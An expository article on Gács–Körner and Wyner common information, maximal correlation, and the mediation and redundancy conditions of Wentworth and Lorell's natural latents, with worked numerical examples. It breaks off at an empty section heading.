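# Wyner common information and its use in natural latent theory

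## Mutual information and the Gács–Körner common part

Aaron Wyner defined Wyner common information in 1975 as the smallest number of bits that a hidden variable must carry to account for all of the dependence between two correlated random variables. Two years earlier, Péter Gács and János Körner had proposed a different measure, the number of bits that two people could both work out with certainty, one seeing only the first variable and the other only the second. Both measures address whether an actual variable carries what two correlated variables share. Romashchenko (2000), in *Pairs of Words with Nonmaterializable Mutual Information*, posed this question for strings of symbols rather than random variables, asking whether one can always "materialize" shared information.

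The question has recently become useful outside coding theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain those observations with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. The agents might be a person and an AI system, or a scientist today and one working under a later theory. Knowing the number of shared bits is not enough for this purpose, because translating one agent's concepts into another's requires a specific variable.

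### The basic quantities

X and Y stand for the two observed variables. Logarithms are to base 2, so every quantity comes out in bits.

The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how uncertain X is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y. If X is the roll of the eight-sided die and Y records whether the roll is even, then H(X|Y) = 2, because four equally likely rolls remain. The difference is the mutual information,

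I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

which is 1 bit for the die. Mutual information is symmetric (the roll also removes the whole 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is even), and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X when Z is already known. It can be larger than I(X;Y). If X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match, then I(X;Y) = 0, but I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit because anyone who knows Z can infer one toss from the other. When I(X;Y|Z) = 0, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of repeated rolls of a die with an unknown bias, where early rolls help predict later ones, but not for someone who knows the bias. The bias is a latent, written Λ, which is an unobserved variable that a model introduces to explain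 the observed ones.

One small example will recur. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y equal X with probability 1 − p and the opposite of X with probability p. Information theorists call this a doubly symmetric binary source; "noisy bit pair" is shorter. Y is itself a fair bit, so H(Y) = 1. To someone who knows X, the only open question about Y is whether the flip occurred, so H(Y|X) = h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Hence

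I(X;Y) = 1 − h(p).

This comes to 1 bit at p = 0, 0.955 bits at p = 0.005, 0.714 at p = 0.05 and 0.531 at p = 0.1. The calculation gives only an amount. It does not identify a variable with 0.531 bits of entropy that can be computed from X alone and also from Y alone.

### What two observers can both compute

Gács and Körner's answer of 1973 takes possession literally. Alice sees only X and applies a function f to it. Bob sees only Y and applies a function g. They choose the functions together beforehand, and the two outputs must be equal with probability 1. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy such an output can have:

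C_GK(X;Y) = max H(f(X)), subject to f(X) = g(Y) with certainty.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate the idea with two perception systems at a road junction. The systems come from different manufacturers and label the same passing objects with different vocabularies. When one system's label is "car", the other's may be "sedan" or "SUV". Both systems can always use a constant label such as "object", but it carries no information. The finest labelling that both can compute from their own outputs has three values: light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person.

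The best f and g can be found directly from a graph, as Yu and Tan (2022) describe in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*. The graph has the values of X on the left and the values of Y on the right, with an edge between x and y whenever the pair (x, y) has positive probability. If an edge joins x to y, then f(x) must equal g(y), since otherwise the outputs would differ with positive probability. If another edge joins y to x′, then f(x′) = g(y) = f(x). The output must therefore be constant on each connected component of the graph. Alice can determine the component from x, and Bob can determine the same component from y, so the component label is the most informative variable that both can compute. This label is the common part of X and Y, written J, and C_GK = H(J).

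Take an example from Karakasis and Saad. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C). The joint probabilities are:

| | Y = 00 | Y = 01 | Y = 10 | Y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The positive entries form two blocks with no edge between them. Each block has probability 1/2, so the common part is A, which is one bit. The mutual information is also one bit, and in this case the answer to the opening question is yes.

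Now change the table slightly. Let C be a noisy copy of B that disagrees with it a tenth of the time. All the zeros stay where they were, so J is still A and C_GK is still 1 bit, but the mutual information rises to 1.531 bits. The general relation is

I(X;Y) = H(J) + I(X;Y|J),

which holds because J is a function of X and also a function of Y. The first term is the part of the shared information that an actual variable carries. The second is dependence that remains after both observers know the common part, and in the altered table it amounts to 0.531 bits. It follows that C_GK never exceeds the mutual information, and that the two are equal only when X and Y are independent given J.

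A common cause does not guarantee a common part. In another example from Karakasis and Saad, X is 1 when A and B are both 1, and Y is 1 when A and C are both 1. The bit A produces all of the mutual information, about 0.074 bits. But all four combinations of X and Y are possible, so the graph has a single component and C_GK = 0. An observer who sees X = 0 cannot tell whether A or B was 0.

### The effect of a little noise

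At p = 0, the graph of the noisy bit pair has two separate edges, one from X = 0 to Y = 0 and one from X = 1 to Y = 1, so the common part is the bit itself and C_GK = 1. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the two crossing edges connect the graph into one component, so the common part is a constant and C_GK = 0. This holds even at p = 0.0001, where the mutual information is 0.9985 bits.

The reason is that the graph records which pairs are possible but not how probable they are. In *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, written in 1974 and published in 2006, Ahlswede and Körner concede that this dependence on the zeros of the table alone may look unsatisfactory, and they report that Wyner rejected the Gács–Körner notion for that reason. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) note in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*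 that C_GK is a discontinuous function of the joint distribution, whereas Wyner's measure is continuous. No finite sample can distinguish an event of probability zero from a very rare one, so data alone can never establish that C_GK is positive.

### Long sequences do not help

The problem might come from requiring perfect agreement on a single draw. Error-correcting codes use long blocks to make errors rare with modest redundancy, and perhaps Alice and Bob could do something similar.

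Gács and Körner started from a looser problem, in which Alice receives n independent draws of X, Bob receives the n matching draws of Y, and they may disagree with a small probability that vanishes as n grows. They proved that the highest achievable number of agreed bits per draw is H(J), the same value as before. Alice and Bob can achieve this rate without errors by applying f and g to each draw separately. To prove that no higher rate is possible, Yu and Tan use a lemma of Csiszár and Narayan. By this lemma, if the outputs agree with probability close to 1, then Alice's output is almost entirely a function of the sequence of common parts J₁, …, Jₙ, so its entropy per draw cannot exceed H(J) in the limit. Gács and Körner's own formulation counts the possible outputs and requires them to be nearly equally likely. In that formulation, the limit is still H(J) for any fixed probability of disagreement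 below 1.

Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, relaxes the problem in another way. Each sequence need only almost determine the shared variable, meaning that the uncertainty left after seeing either sequence, measured in bits per draw, tends to zero. The rate is again zero unless the joint table has a block structure. Viswanatha, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources*, call the original result "fundamentally negative". That seems fair, since even with block coding Alice and Bob can extract only the common bits they held from the start.

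### Witsenhausen's criterion

Even with a rate of zero, Alice and Bob might agree on one bit in total from a million draws, which is almost nothing per draw but is still a shared variable. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that they cannot agree on even a single bit without communicating, unless they had a common part to begin with (summarised in Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019, *Communication for Generating Correlation*).

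His tool was the maximal correlation of X and Y, which Hirschfeld and Gebelein had introduced and Rényi had studied further. It is the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y:

ρₘ(X;Y) = sup E[f(X) g(Y)], over functions f and g with mean 0 and variance 1.

The maximal correlation ρₘ lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only for independent variables. If X and Y have a non-constant common part, then some non-constant f(X) equals some g(Y) with probability 1, and after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1 the two have correlation 1. So a non-constant common part requires ρₘ = 1. For variables with finitely many values the converse also holds, because two standardised variables with correlation 1 are equal with probability 1. Karakasis and Saad give two conditions, either of which is enough to extend the converse to continuous variables. Either one of the two variables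 takes finitely many values, or the joint distribution satisfies a square-integrability condition.

For the noisy bit pair, ρₘ = |1 − 2p|, because the only function of a fair bit with mean 0 and variance 1, up to sign, sends its two values to +1 and −1. Kamath and Anantharam (2015), in *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions*, explain why more draws don't help. Applying a function to each of two variables cannot raise their maximal correlation, and the maximal correlation of several independent pairs is the largest among the individual pairs. If p is below one half, any bits that Alice and Bob compute from n draws therefore have correlation at most 1 − 2p. Two fair bits that disagree with probability q have correlation 1 − 2q, so q cannot be smaller than p for any n.

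At p = 0.005, Alice and Bob will disagree in at least one of every 200 attempts on average, and they achieve this minimum if each reports the first bit received. Pooling draws can increase disagreement. If both report the majority value over a long run of draws, the chance that they differ tends to arccos(1 − 2p)/π, or about 4.5%, nine times the rate for a single bit. *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016) reproduces a guarantee of the same form, due to Witsenhausen, that two parties can use any pair of variables to produce fair bits that differ with probability at most arccos(ρₘ)/π.

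The criterion is most useful where the graph doesn't help, as with Gaussian variables, for which every pair of values has probability zero. The maximal correlation of a jointly Gaussian pair is |ρ|, where ρ is its ordinary correlation coefficient. Unless one variable is an exact linear function of the other, |ρ| is below 1, so the common part is constant and C_GK = 0. The mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 1.20 bits at ρ = 0.9 and 2.83 bits at ρ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

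Karakasis and Saad describe two microphones that record one speaker, each with its own background noise. If the voice and the noise are Gaussian and the voice makes up 99% of the variance of each recording, a pair of simultaneous samples has correlation 0.99, 2.83 bits of mutual information and no common part. The samples are independent given the voice, so the voice explains all of their dependence, but neither microphone's output determines the voice exactly.

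## Wyner common information: the least a mediator must carry

The voice in the microphone example is a mediator, a latent given which the two observables are independent. Most pairs of variables have many mediators, and some carry far more information than others. Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, asked how little a mediator can carry:

C_W(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all Λ for which I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

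If X and Y take finitely many values, some Λ attains this minimum. Yu and Tan note that Λ can be chosen to have at most as many values as there are pairs (x, y).

A mediator Λ splits the joint probability table of X and Y into layers, one for each value of Λ, that add up to the whole table. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) show in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* that a split corresponds to a mediator exactly when every layer is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which means that X and Y are independent within each layer.

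Wyner's measure minimises I(X,Y;Λ), which equals H(Λ) minus H(Λ|X,Y), the randomness in Λ that cannot be recovered from both observables. In *Exact Common Information* (2014), Kumar, Li and El Gamal minimise H(Λ) instead, because they require two generators to reproduce the joint distribution exactly rather than approximately. In one of their examples, X is a fair bit, and Y is blank with probability 0.8 and otherwise equals X. The smallest possible H(Λ) is 0.922 bits, which Y itself attains, while C_W is 0.722 bits. If one latent is used for a long sequence of draws from this pair, the minimum entropy per draw approaches C_W. For the noisy bit pair it stays above C_W, as *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* (2018) proves.

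### The noisy bit pair

Take p = 0.1. X is a mediator, since nothing remains for Y to reveal about X once Λ = X, and it carries 1 bit. A cheaper mediator is a fair bit Λ that reaches the two observers through independent noise: X is Λ with a flip of probability a, and Y is Λ with another flip of probability a. X and Y differ when exactly one of the flips occurs, so 2a(1 − a) must equal p. This gives

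a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2 = 0.0528.

The two layers of the joint table are then:

| | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.4486 | 0.0014 | 0.45 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.05 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.05 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.0014 | 0.4486 | 0.45 |

To find what Λ carries, subtract the uncertainty that remains after learning Λ from the uncertainty in the pair:

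I(X,Y;Λ) = H(X,Y) − H(X|Λ) − H(Y|Λ) = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a) = 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits.

This is less than the full bit of entropy in Λ because X and Y do not fully determine Λ. When they agree, Λ matches them with probability 0.997, but when they disagree, Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, 0.127 bits of uncertainty about Λ remain.

Wyner proved that no mediator does better. One way to see this is to write the values of X and Y as +1 and −1, and let u and v be their means given Λ. Since X and Y are independent given Λ, the average of uv equals the average of XY, which is 1 − 2p. Because u² + v² ≥ 2uv, the average of u² + v² is at least 2(1 − 2p). The entropy of a ±1 variable with mean u is h((1 − u)/2), which is decreasing and concave in u². By Jensen's inequality, H(X|Λ) + H(Y|Λ) is largest when u² and v² both equal 1 − 2p for every value of Λ. This corresponds to flips of probability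 a, so any mediator must carry at least 1 + h(p) − 2h(a) bits about X and Y.

### Bounds on C_W

For any pair of variables with finitely many values,

C_GK ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C_W ≤ min(H(X), H(Y)).

The decomposition of I(X;Y) by the common part has already given the first inequality.

Every mediator Λ carries at least the mutual information between X and Y, that is, I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ I(X;Y). Expanding I(X;Λ,Y) in both possible orders gives I(X;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Λ|Y). Since Λ is a mediator, I(X;Y|Λ) = 0, and I(X;Λ|Y) cannot be negative, so I(X;Λ) ≥ I(X;Y). The pair (X, Y) contains at least as much information about Λ as X does alone, so I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ I(X;Λ) ≥ I(X;Y).

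The upper bound comes from using the observables themselves as mediators (Xu, Liu and Chen, 2013, *Wyner's Common Information*). Setting Λ = X gives I(X,Y;Λ) = H(X), and setting Λ = Y gives I(X,Y;Λ) = H(Y).

All four quantities can differ. In the earlier example, X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), where A and B are independent fair bits and C is a copy of B that is wrong a tenth of the time. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) proves that C_W adds up over independent pairs, so C_W(X; Y) is 1 bit from A plus 0.873 bits from the noisy pair (B, C). The chain for this example is 1 ≤ 1.531 ≤ 1.873 ≤ 2.

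### One shared message and two private ones

Wyner's first theorem gives C_W a meaning in data compression, using a system that Robert Gray and Wyner had studied earlier, now called the Gray–Wyner network. An encoder sees n independent draws of (X, Y) and sends three messages to two decoders, one of which must reproduce the X sequence and the other the Y sequence. Both decoders receive a shared message at R₀ bits per draw. Each also receives a private message, at rate R₁ for the X decoder and R₂ for the Y decoder.

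The messages together determine both sequences, so the total rate cannot be less than H(X,Y), which is 1.469 bits for the noisy bit pair at p = 0.1. If the encoder puts everything in the shared message, the total meets this limit, but each decoder also receives data that only the other one needs. If the encoder uses only private messages, the total is H(X) + H(Y) = 2 bits. The extra 0.531 bits are the mutual information, which the encoder has in effect sent twice. C_W is the smallest shared rate at which the total can still be H(X,Y).

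The proof rests on Gray and Wyner's description of the achievable rates. Apart from an arbitrarily small margin, three rates suffice exactly when some latent Λ satisfies R₀ ≥ I(X,Y;Λ), R₁ ≥ H(X|Λ) and R₂ ≥ H(Y|Λ). The sum of these lower limits is

I(X,Y;Λ) + H(X|Λ) + H(Y|Λ) = H(X,Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The last term is the waste, which is zero exactly when Λ is a mediator. So the smallest shared rate without waste is the smallest I(X,Y;Λ) among mediators.

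For the noisy bit pair, the encoder and decoders can agree in advance on a list of slightly more than 2^(0.873n) bit sequences. The encoder looks for a listed sequence that differs from each of the X and Y sequences in about 5.3% of places, and sends its position in the list as the shared message. Each private message then specifies where that decoder's target differs from the listed sequence, which takes h(0.0528) = 0.298 bits per draw. The total is 0.873 + 0.298 + 0.298 = 1.469 bits per draw. Sending X as the shared message reaches the same total, with R₀ = 1, R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 0.469.

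### Two generators with shared random bits

In Wyner's second theorem, two generators must each produce a sequence so that the joint distribution of the two sequences resembles that of n draws of (X, Y). They don't observe X or Y and cannot communicate, but they receive the same nR random bits, and each has its own source of randomness. C_W is the smallest R at which the approximation error can vanish as n grows. Wyner measured the error by the relative entropy between the actual and the intended distribution, divided by n. According to Yu and Tan, the threshold is the same without the division, or with total variation distance in place of relative entropy.

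The construction starts with a mediator Λ and a random list of 2^(nR) sequences of its values. The shared string selects one sequence from the list. The first generator draws each x from the distribution of X given the corresponding value of Λ, and the second does the same for Y. With noisy bits, each generator copies the selected sequence and independently flips each bit with probability 5.3%.

A selected sequence produces only outputs near it, so a list that is too short leaves gaps in the distribution. By the soft-covering lemma, a suitable list leaves no appreciable gaps once R exceeds I(X,Y;Λ). A mediator with one bit of entropy therefore requires only 0.873 shared bits per draw. The private flips make the outputs of neighbouring sequences overlap, so a small fraction of the 2ⁿ possible sequences is enough.

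No rate below C_W works. The generators share only the string M, so M is a mediator for their outputs at every position. If the outputs match the intended distribution exactly, then nR ≥ H(M) ≥ I(Xⁿ,Yⁿ;M). Because the n draws are independent of one another, the last quantity is at least the sum of the n terms I(Xᵢ,Yᵢ;M). Each term is at least C_W, so R ≥ C_W. The full proof shows that a vanishing approximation error does not change the limit.

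### Gaussian pairs

Let X and Y be jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. A mediator comes from writing

X = √ρ Λ + √(1−ρ) N₁ and Y = √ρ Λ + √(1−ρ) N₂,

where Λ, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Given Λ, each observable has variance 1 − ρ. It follows that

I(X,Y;Λ) = ½ log[(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ)²] = ½ log[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

Xu and colleagues proved that this equals C_W. The argument used for noisy bits also works here with little change. If u and v are again the means of X and Y given a mediator, the average of uv is ρ, so the averages of u² and v² sum to at least 2ρ. Given the mediator, the average variances of X and Y are 1 minus the average of u² and 1 minus the average of v², so their product is at most (1 − ρ)². Since a Gaussian has the largest entropy of any variable with its variance, no mediator can leave more uncertainty about X and Y than the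 one above. In both examples, each observable's correlation with the best mediator is the square root of its correlation with the other observable.

Subtracting the mutual information, −½ log(1 − ρ²), gives

C_W − I(X;Y) = log(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.9, C_W is 2.124 bits and the mutual information is 1.198 bits, a difference of 0.926 bits. For the two microphones, where ρ = 0.99, the speaker's voice is the best possible mediator and carries 3.818 bits, while the mutual information is 2.826 bits. The difference is always below 1 bit, but it is largest relative to the mutual information when the dependence is weak. At ρ = 0.1, the mutual information is 0.007 bits and C_W is 0.145 bits, about twenty times as much.

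The first theorem must change for continuous variables, because no finite message can reproduce them perfectly. Xu and colleagues allow each decoder a limited average error and set the total rate to the lowest at which a joint description can meet both limits. Under mild conditions, the smallest shared rate at that total is C_W whenever both error limits are small enough. They find the same for noisy bits when neither decoder is allowed to get more than a fraction a of its bits wrong. When both limits equal a, which is 5.3% at p = 0.1, the shared message suffices without private ones.

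### The effect of noise and of further variables

The values below show how differently the measures respond to noise in the noisy bit pair.

| p | C_GK | I(X;Y) | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.610 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C_W declines smoothly as the noise grows. Wang and colleagues prove that, on any fixed finite set of values, the size of a change in the joint distribution is enough to bound the resulting change in C_W.

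A small change to the table cannot raise C_W by much. If the change is small enough, we can write the altered table as 1 − δ times the old table plus a remainder of total probability δ, with δ small. We then keep the old mediator for the first part and set the latent equal to the pair (x, y) for the remainder. This gives an exact mediator of the altered pair that carries only slightly more information than the old one. A small change cannot lower C_W by much either, because a limit of mediators with a bounded number of values is again a mediator.

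The two measures also respond in opposite ways to added observables. Liu, Xu and Chen (2010), in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables*, define C_W for many variables by requiring that all of them be independent given Λ. Any latent that meets this requirement for a set of variables also meets it for every subset, so adding a variable cannot lower C_W. Adding a variable cannot raise the Gács–Körner measure, because if every variable in the larger set determines a label, so does every variable in the subset.

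In their first example, S, T and U are independent fair bits, and X = (S, T), Y = (T, U) and Z = (U, S). Each pair of variables shares one bit, so C_W and the Gács–Körner measure are both 1 bit for each pair. For all three variables together, C_W is 3 bits and the Gács–Körner measure is 0. Liu and colleagues reasonably suggest that the name "common information" doesn't suit Wyner's measure for more than two variables.

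A second example extends the noisy bit pair by adding more copies of the hidden bit Λ, each flipped independently with probability a. At a = 0.0528, C_W rises from 0.873 bits for two copies to 0.953 for three, and it approaches 1 bit as the number of copies grows. An observer who sees enough copies can identify Λ almost without error, so the information Λ shares with the copies is nearly its full entropy.

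### Why C_W is hard to compute

Exact formulas exist for only a few families of distributions. Sula and Gastpar explain that the minimization is difficult because, although I(X,Y;Λ) is a convex function of the rule that assigns Λ to each pair (x, y), the rules that produce mediators do not form a convex set. For the noisy bit pair, reporting X is a valid rule, and so is reporting Y, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them, without revealing the outcome, is not. When the report is 0, X and Y may be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), but never (1,1), so they are not independent. Methods that rely on convexity therefore aren't guaranteed to find the minimum. *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering* (2024) develops numerical algorithms for the problem.

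Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing C_W is NP-hard. Their proof starts with a grid of zeros and ones that has n rows and exactly d ones in each row. Each of the N = nd positions holding a one has probability 1/N. The mediator Λ = X carries log n bits. Since each layer of a mediator is a column times a row, its positive entries fill a rectangle of ones, formed by some choice of rows and columns. If no such rectangle has more than d entries, then H(X,Y|Λ) ≤ log d for every mediator, so every mediator carries at least log N − log d = log n bits. If a larger rectangle exists, some mediator carries less than log n − 1/(4N²) bits. Computing C_W precisely enough would therefore determine whether the grid contains a large rectangle of ones, a known NP-complete problem.

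The same gap rules out an efficient algorithm that approximates C_W to within 1/(8N²) on every table, unless P = NP. The problem is also hard in general for tables without zeros, with a similar limit on accuracy.

Replacing X and Y with sufficient statistics can shrink their joint probability table without changing C_W, as Xu and Zheng (2025) show in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*. A sufficient statistic s(X) is a function of X that preserves everything X reveals about Y, and t(Y) does the same for what Y reveals about X. The proof replaces any mediator Λ with a new latent that depends only on s(X) and t(Y) and has the same joint distribution with them as Λ does. The new latent still makes X and Y independent, and it carries I(Λ;X,Y|s(X),t(Y)) fewer bits about them than Λ. The best mediator therefore depends on the data only through s(X) and t(Y).

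In practice, one can merge values of X that imply the same distribution for Y, and values of Y that imply the same distribution for X. When X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C) with A, B and C independent, this reduces the four-by-four table to a two-by-two table for A alone, which gives C_W = 1 bit. Xu and Zheng propose using neural networks to learn sufficient statistics from high-dimensional data before estimating C_W, but the learned features are guaranteed to have the same C_W as the data only if they are sufficient. Merging does not make the worst case easier, because some tables have no values that can be merged.

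## Mediation and redundancy compared with the two measures

In the Gács–Körner problem, Alice sees only X and Bob sees only Y. In Wentworth and Lorell's translation problem, both agents model the pair (X, Y) and agree on its probabilities, but Alice uses a latent Λ_A and Bob uses a latent Λ_B. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, even if their models of the rest of the world differ.

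Two theories can make identical predictions with quite different internal parts, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. Wentworth and Lorell narrow it by assuming that agents divide the data into X and Y in the same way and that each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between X and Y.

### The two conditions

The second assumption is mediation, which is Wyner's constraint I(X;Y|Λ) = 0. For an approximate mediator, I(X;Y|Λ) is the mediation error.

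The other condition is redundancy. A latent is a redund when each observable alone determines it, so H(Λ|X) = 0 and H(Λ|Y) = 0. Then Λ = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g, which is the Gács–Körner constraint. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which is visible in any small patch of a photograph of the frame. For an approximate redund, H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are at most some small ε.

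Either condition is easy to meet alone, because a constant is always a redund and X is always a mediator. A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X and Y are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives the temperature very precisely, and the two states are very nearly independent given the temperature.

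### The earlier, stochastic form of redundancy

In a version of the paper from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker condition. For two observables it requires I(Λ;Y|X) = 0 and I(Λ;X|Y) = 0, meaning that someone who has seen one observable learns nothing more about Λ from the other. The two kinds of error differ by a single term:

H(Λ|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + H(Λ|X,Y).

The last term is the randomness that remains in Λ once both observables are known. It counts towards the deterministic error on the left but not towards the stochastic error.

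This makes the stochastic form more general but weakens the guarantee. Alice can attach an unrelated coin flip to a stochastic natural latent and the result still qualifies, even though nothing in Bob's model predicts the flip. The March version could guarantee only that Λ_A is a stochastic function of Λ_B. Bob can generate a variable that is related to X and Y as Λ_A is, but he cannot recover the value of Λ_A itself.

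Even that guarantee requires Λ_A and Λ_B to be independent given X and Y. To see why, let X, Y and R be independent fair bits, let Λ_B = R, and let Λ_A record whether R matches X. Λ_B is a mediator because X and Y were already independent. Λ_A on its own reveals nothing about X or Y, so it passes the stochastic test with zero error. But anyone who knows both latents can work out X, so Λ_B does not contain everything that Λ_A can reveal about the observables. Alice can restore the independence by replacing Λ_A with a fresh random draw from its distribution given X and Y, but the guarantee then covers the replacement and not her original latent.

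The September 2025 version avoids these complications by requiring each observable to determine the latent, but continuous latents can fail this stricter condition. In the example of the two microphones, the speaker's voice is a continuous variable, and no finite number of bits would fix its exact value for someone who has a noisy recording, so H(Λ|X) is infinite. The same is true for a temperature unless one rounds it.

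### A mediator determines every redund

Suppose that Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, either of them possibly approximate. The central theorem of Wentworth and Lorell is that Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y).

The stated bound is ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is an upper limit on both redundancy errors. Intuitively, X and Y both contain Λ′, and Λ must mediate whatever X and Y have in common.

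Wentworth and Lorell prove it by manipulating diagrams of conditional independence, but a few lines of algebra are enough. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X removes and the part that remains after X:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|X,Λ).

The second part is at most H(Λ′|X), because extra knowledge cannot increase average uncertainty. The first part can only grow if we add Y to Λ′, and the chain rule then gives

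I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,Y;X|Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ′;X|Y,Λ).

The final term is at most H(Λ′|Y), since X cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than remains given Y. Adding the pieces gives the bound. The argument assumes nothing about the joint distribution of Λ and Λ′ beyond these three errors, so the two latents need not be independent given the observables.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails were in the majority, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Let X and Y be the two batches, Λ the bias, and Λ′ the median of the first batch. Λ is an exact mediator. X determines Λ′ exactly, while Y determines it only approximately, with H(Λ′|Y) = 0.058 bits.

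Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first batch's median is uncertain given the second batch only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. The inequality above halves it directly because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation. It is smaller than 0.058 because the exact bias predicts the first batch better than a second noisy batch does.

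Neither variable in this example is a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of mutual information and the median carries at most one bit, so the batches remain strongly dependent given the median. The bias explains all of the dependence, but it is continuous and no finite batch determines it.

When all the errors are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ. The common part J is an exact redund, so it is a function of every exact mediator. This gives a second proof that C_GK ≤ C_W, because Λ and X each determine J, so I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ I(J;Λ) = H(J). It also shows which information Λ must contain, while the inequality only bounds the amount. If X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), where A is the common part, any latent that fully explains the dependence must reveal the value of A itself, and one bit about something else is not enough.

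### The translation guarantee and its converse

If Λ_A is an exact natural latent, it is a redund. Bob's latent Λ_B is assumed to be a mediator, so the theorem implies that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever mediator Bob uses.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. X is always a mediator, so Bob can use X itself as his latent. If Λ_A is a function of every possible Λ_B, it must therefore be a function of X. Bob could also use Y, so Λ_A must be a function of Y too. These are the two redundancy conditions, and Λ_A is already a mediator, so it is a natural latent.

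The approximate version works the same way. If H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ ε for every exact mediator Λ_B, then choosing X and then Y as Λ_B shows that both redundancy errors of Λ_A are at most ε. Conversely, redundancy errors of at most ε guarantee only the weaker bound H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ 2ε.

The proof of the guarantee uses only Alice's redundancy and Bob's mediation. Alice could satisfy the redundancy condition with a constant, which Bob can compute trivially. Requiring her latent to be a mediator too ensures that she can translate her whole explanation of the dependence. By the same theorem, any other redund Λ′ is then a function of Λ_A. So a natural latent is both the least informative mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the most informative redund.

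The guarantee holds in only one direction. Alice may be unable to reconstruct Bob's latent because it may contain a great deal that hers does not, as it does when he uses X. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in the labels of their values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to be understood should attach words to natural latents, although a listener would still have to work out which word goes with which latent. A scientist could similarly choose concepts that will remain expressible in a later theory, provided that theory also explains all the dependence between the same two parts of the world.

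That proviso is a real restriction. If Bob's latent leaves some dependence unexplained, the unexplained amount adds directly to the bound. In the extreme case Bob has memorised the joint probability table and uses no latent at all, which amounts to a constant Λ_B with a mediation error of I(X;Y). The theorem then gives

H(Λ_A) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(Λ_A|X) + H(Λ_A|Y).

This limits how much information an approximate redund can carry, but it doesn't help Bob find Λ_A. The agents must also agree on where X ends and Y begins, and the theorem provides no way to do so.

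### When an exact natural latent exists

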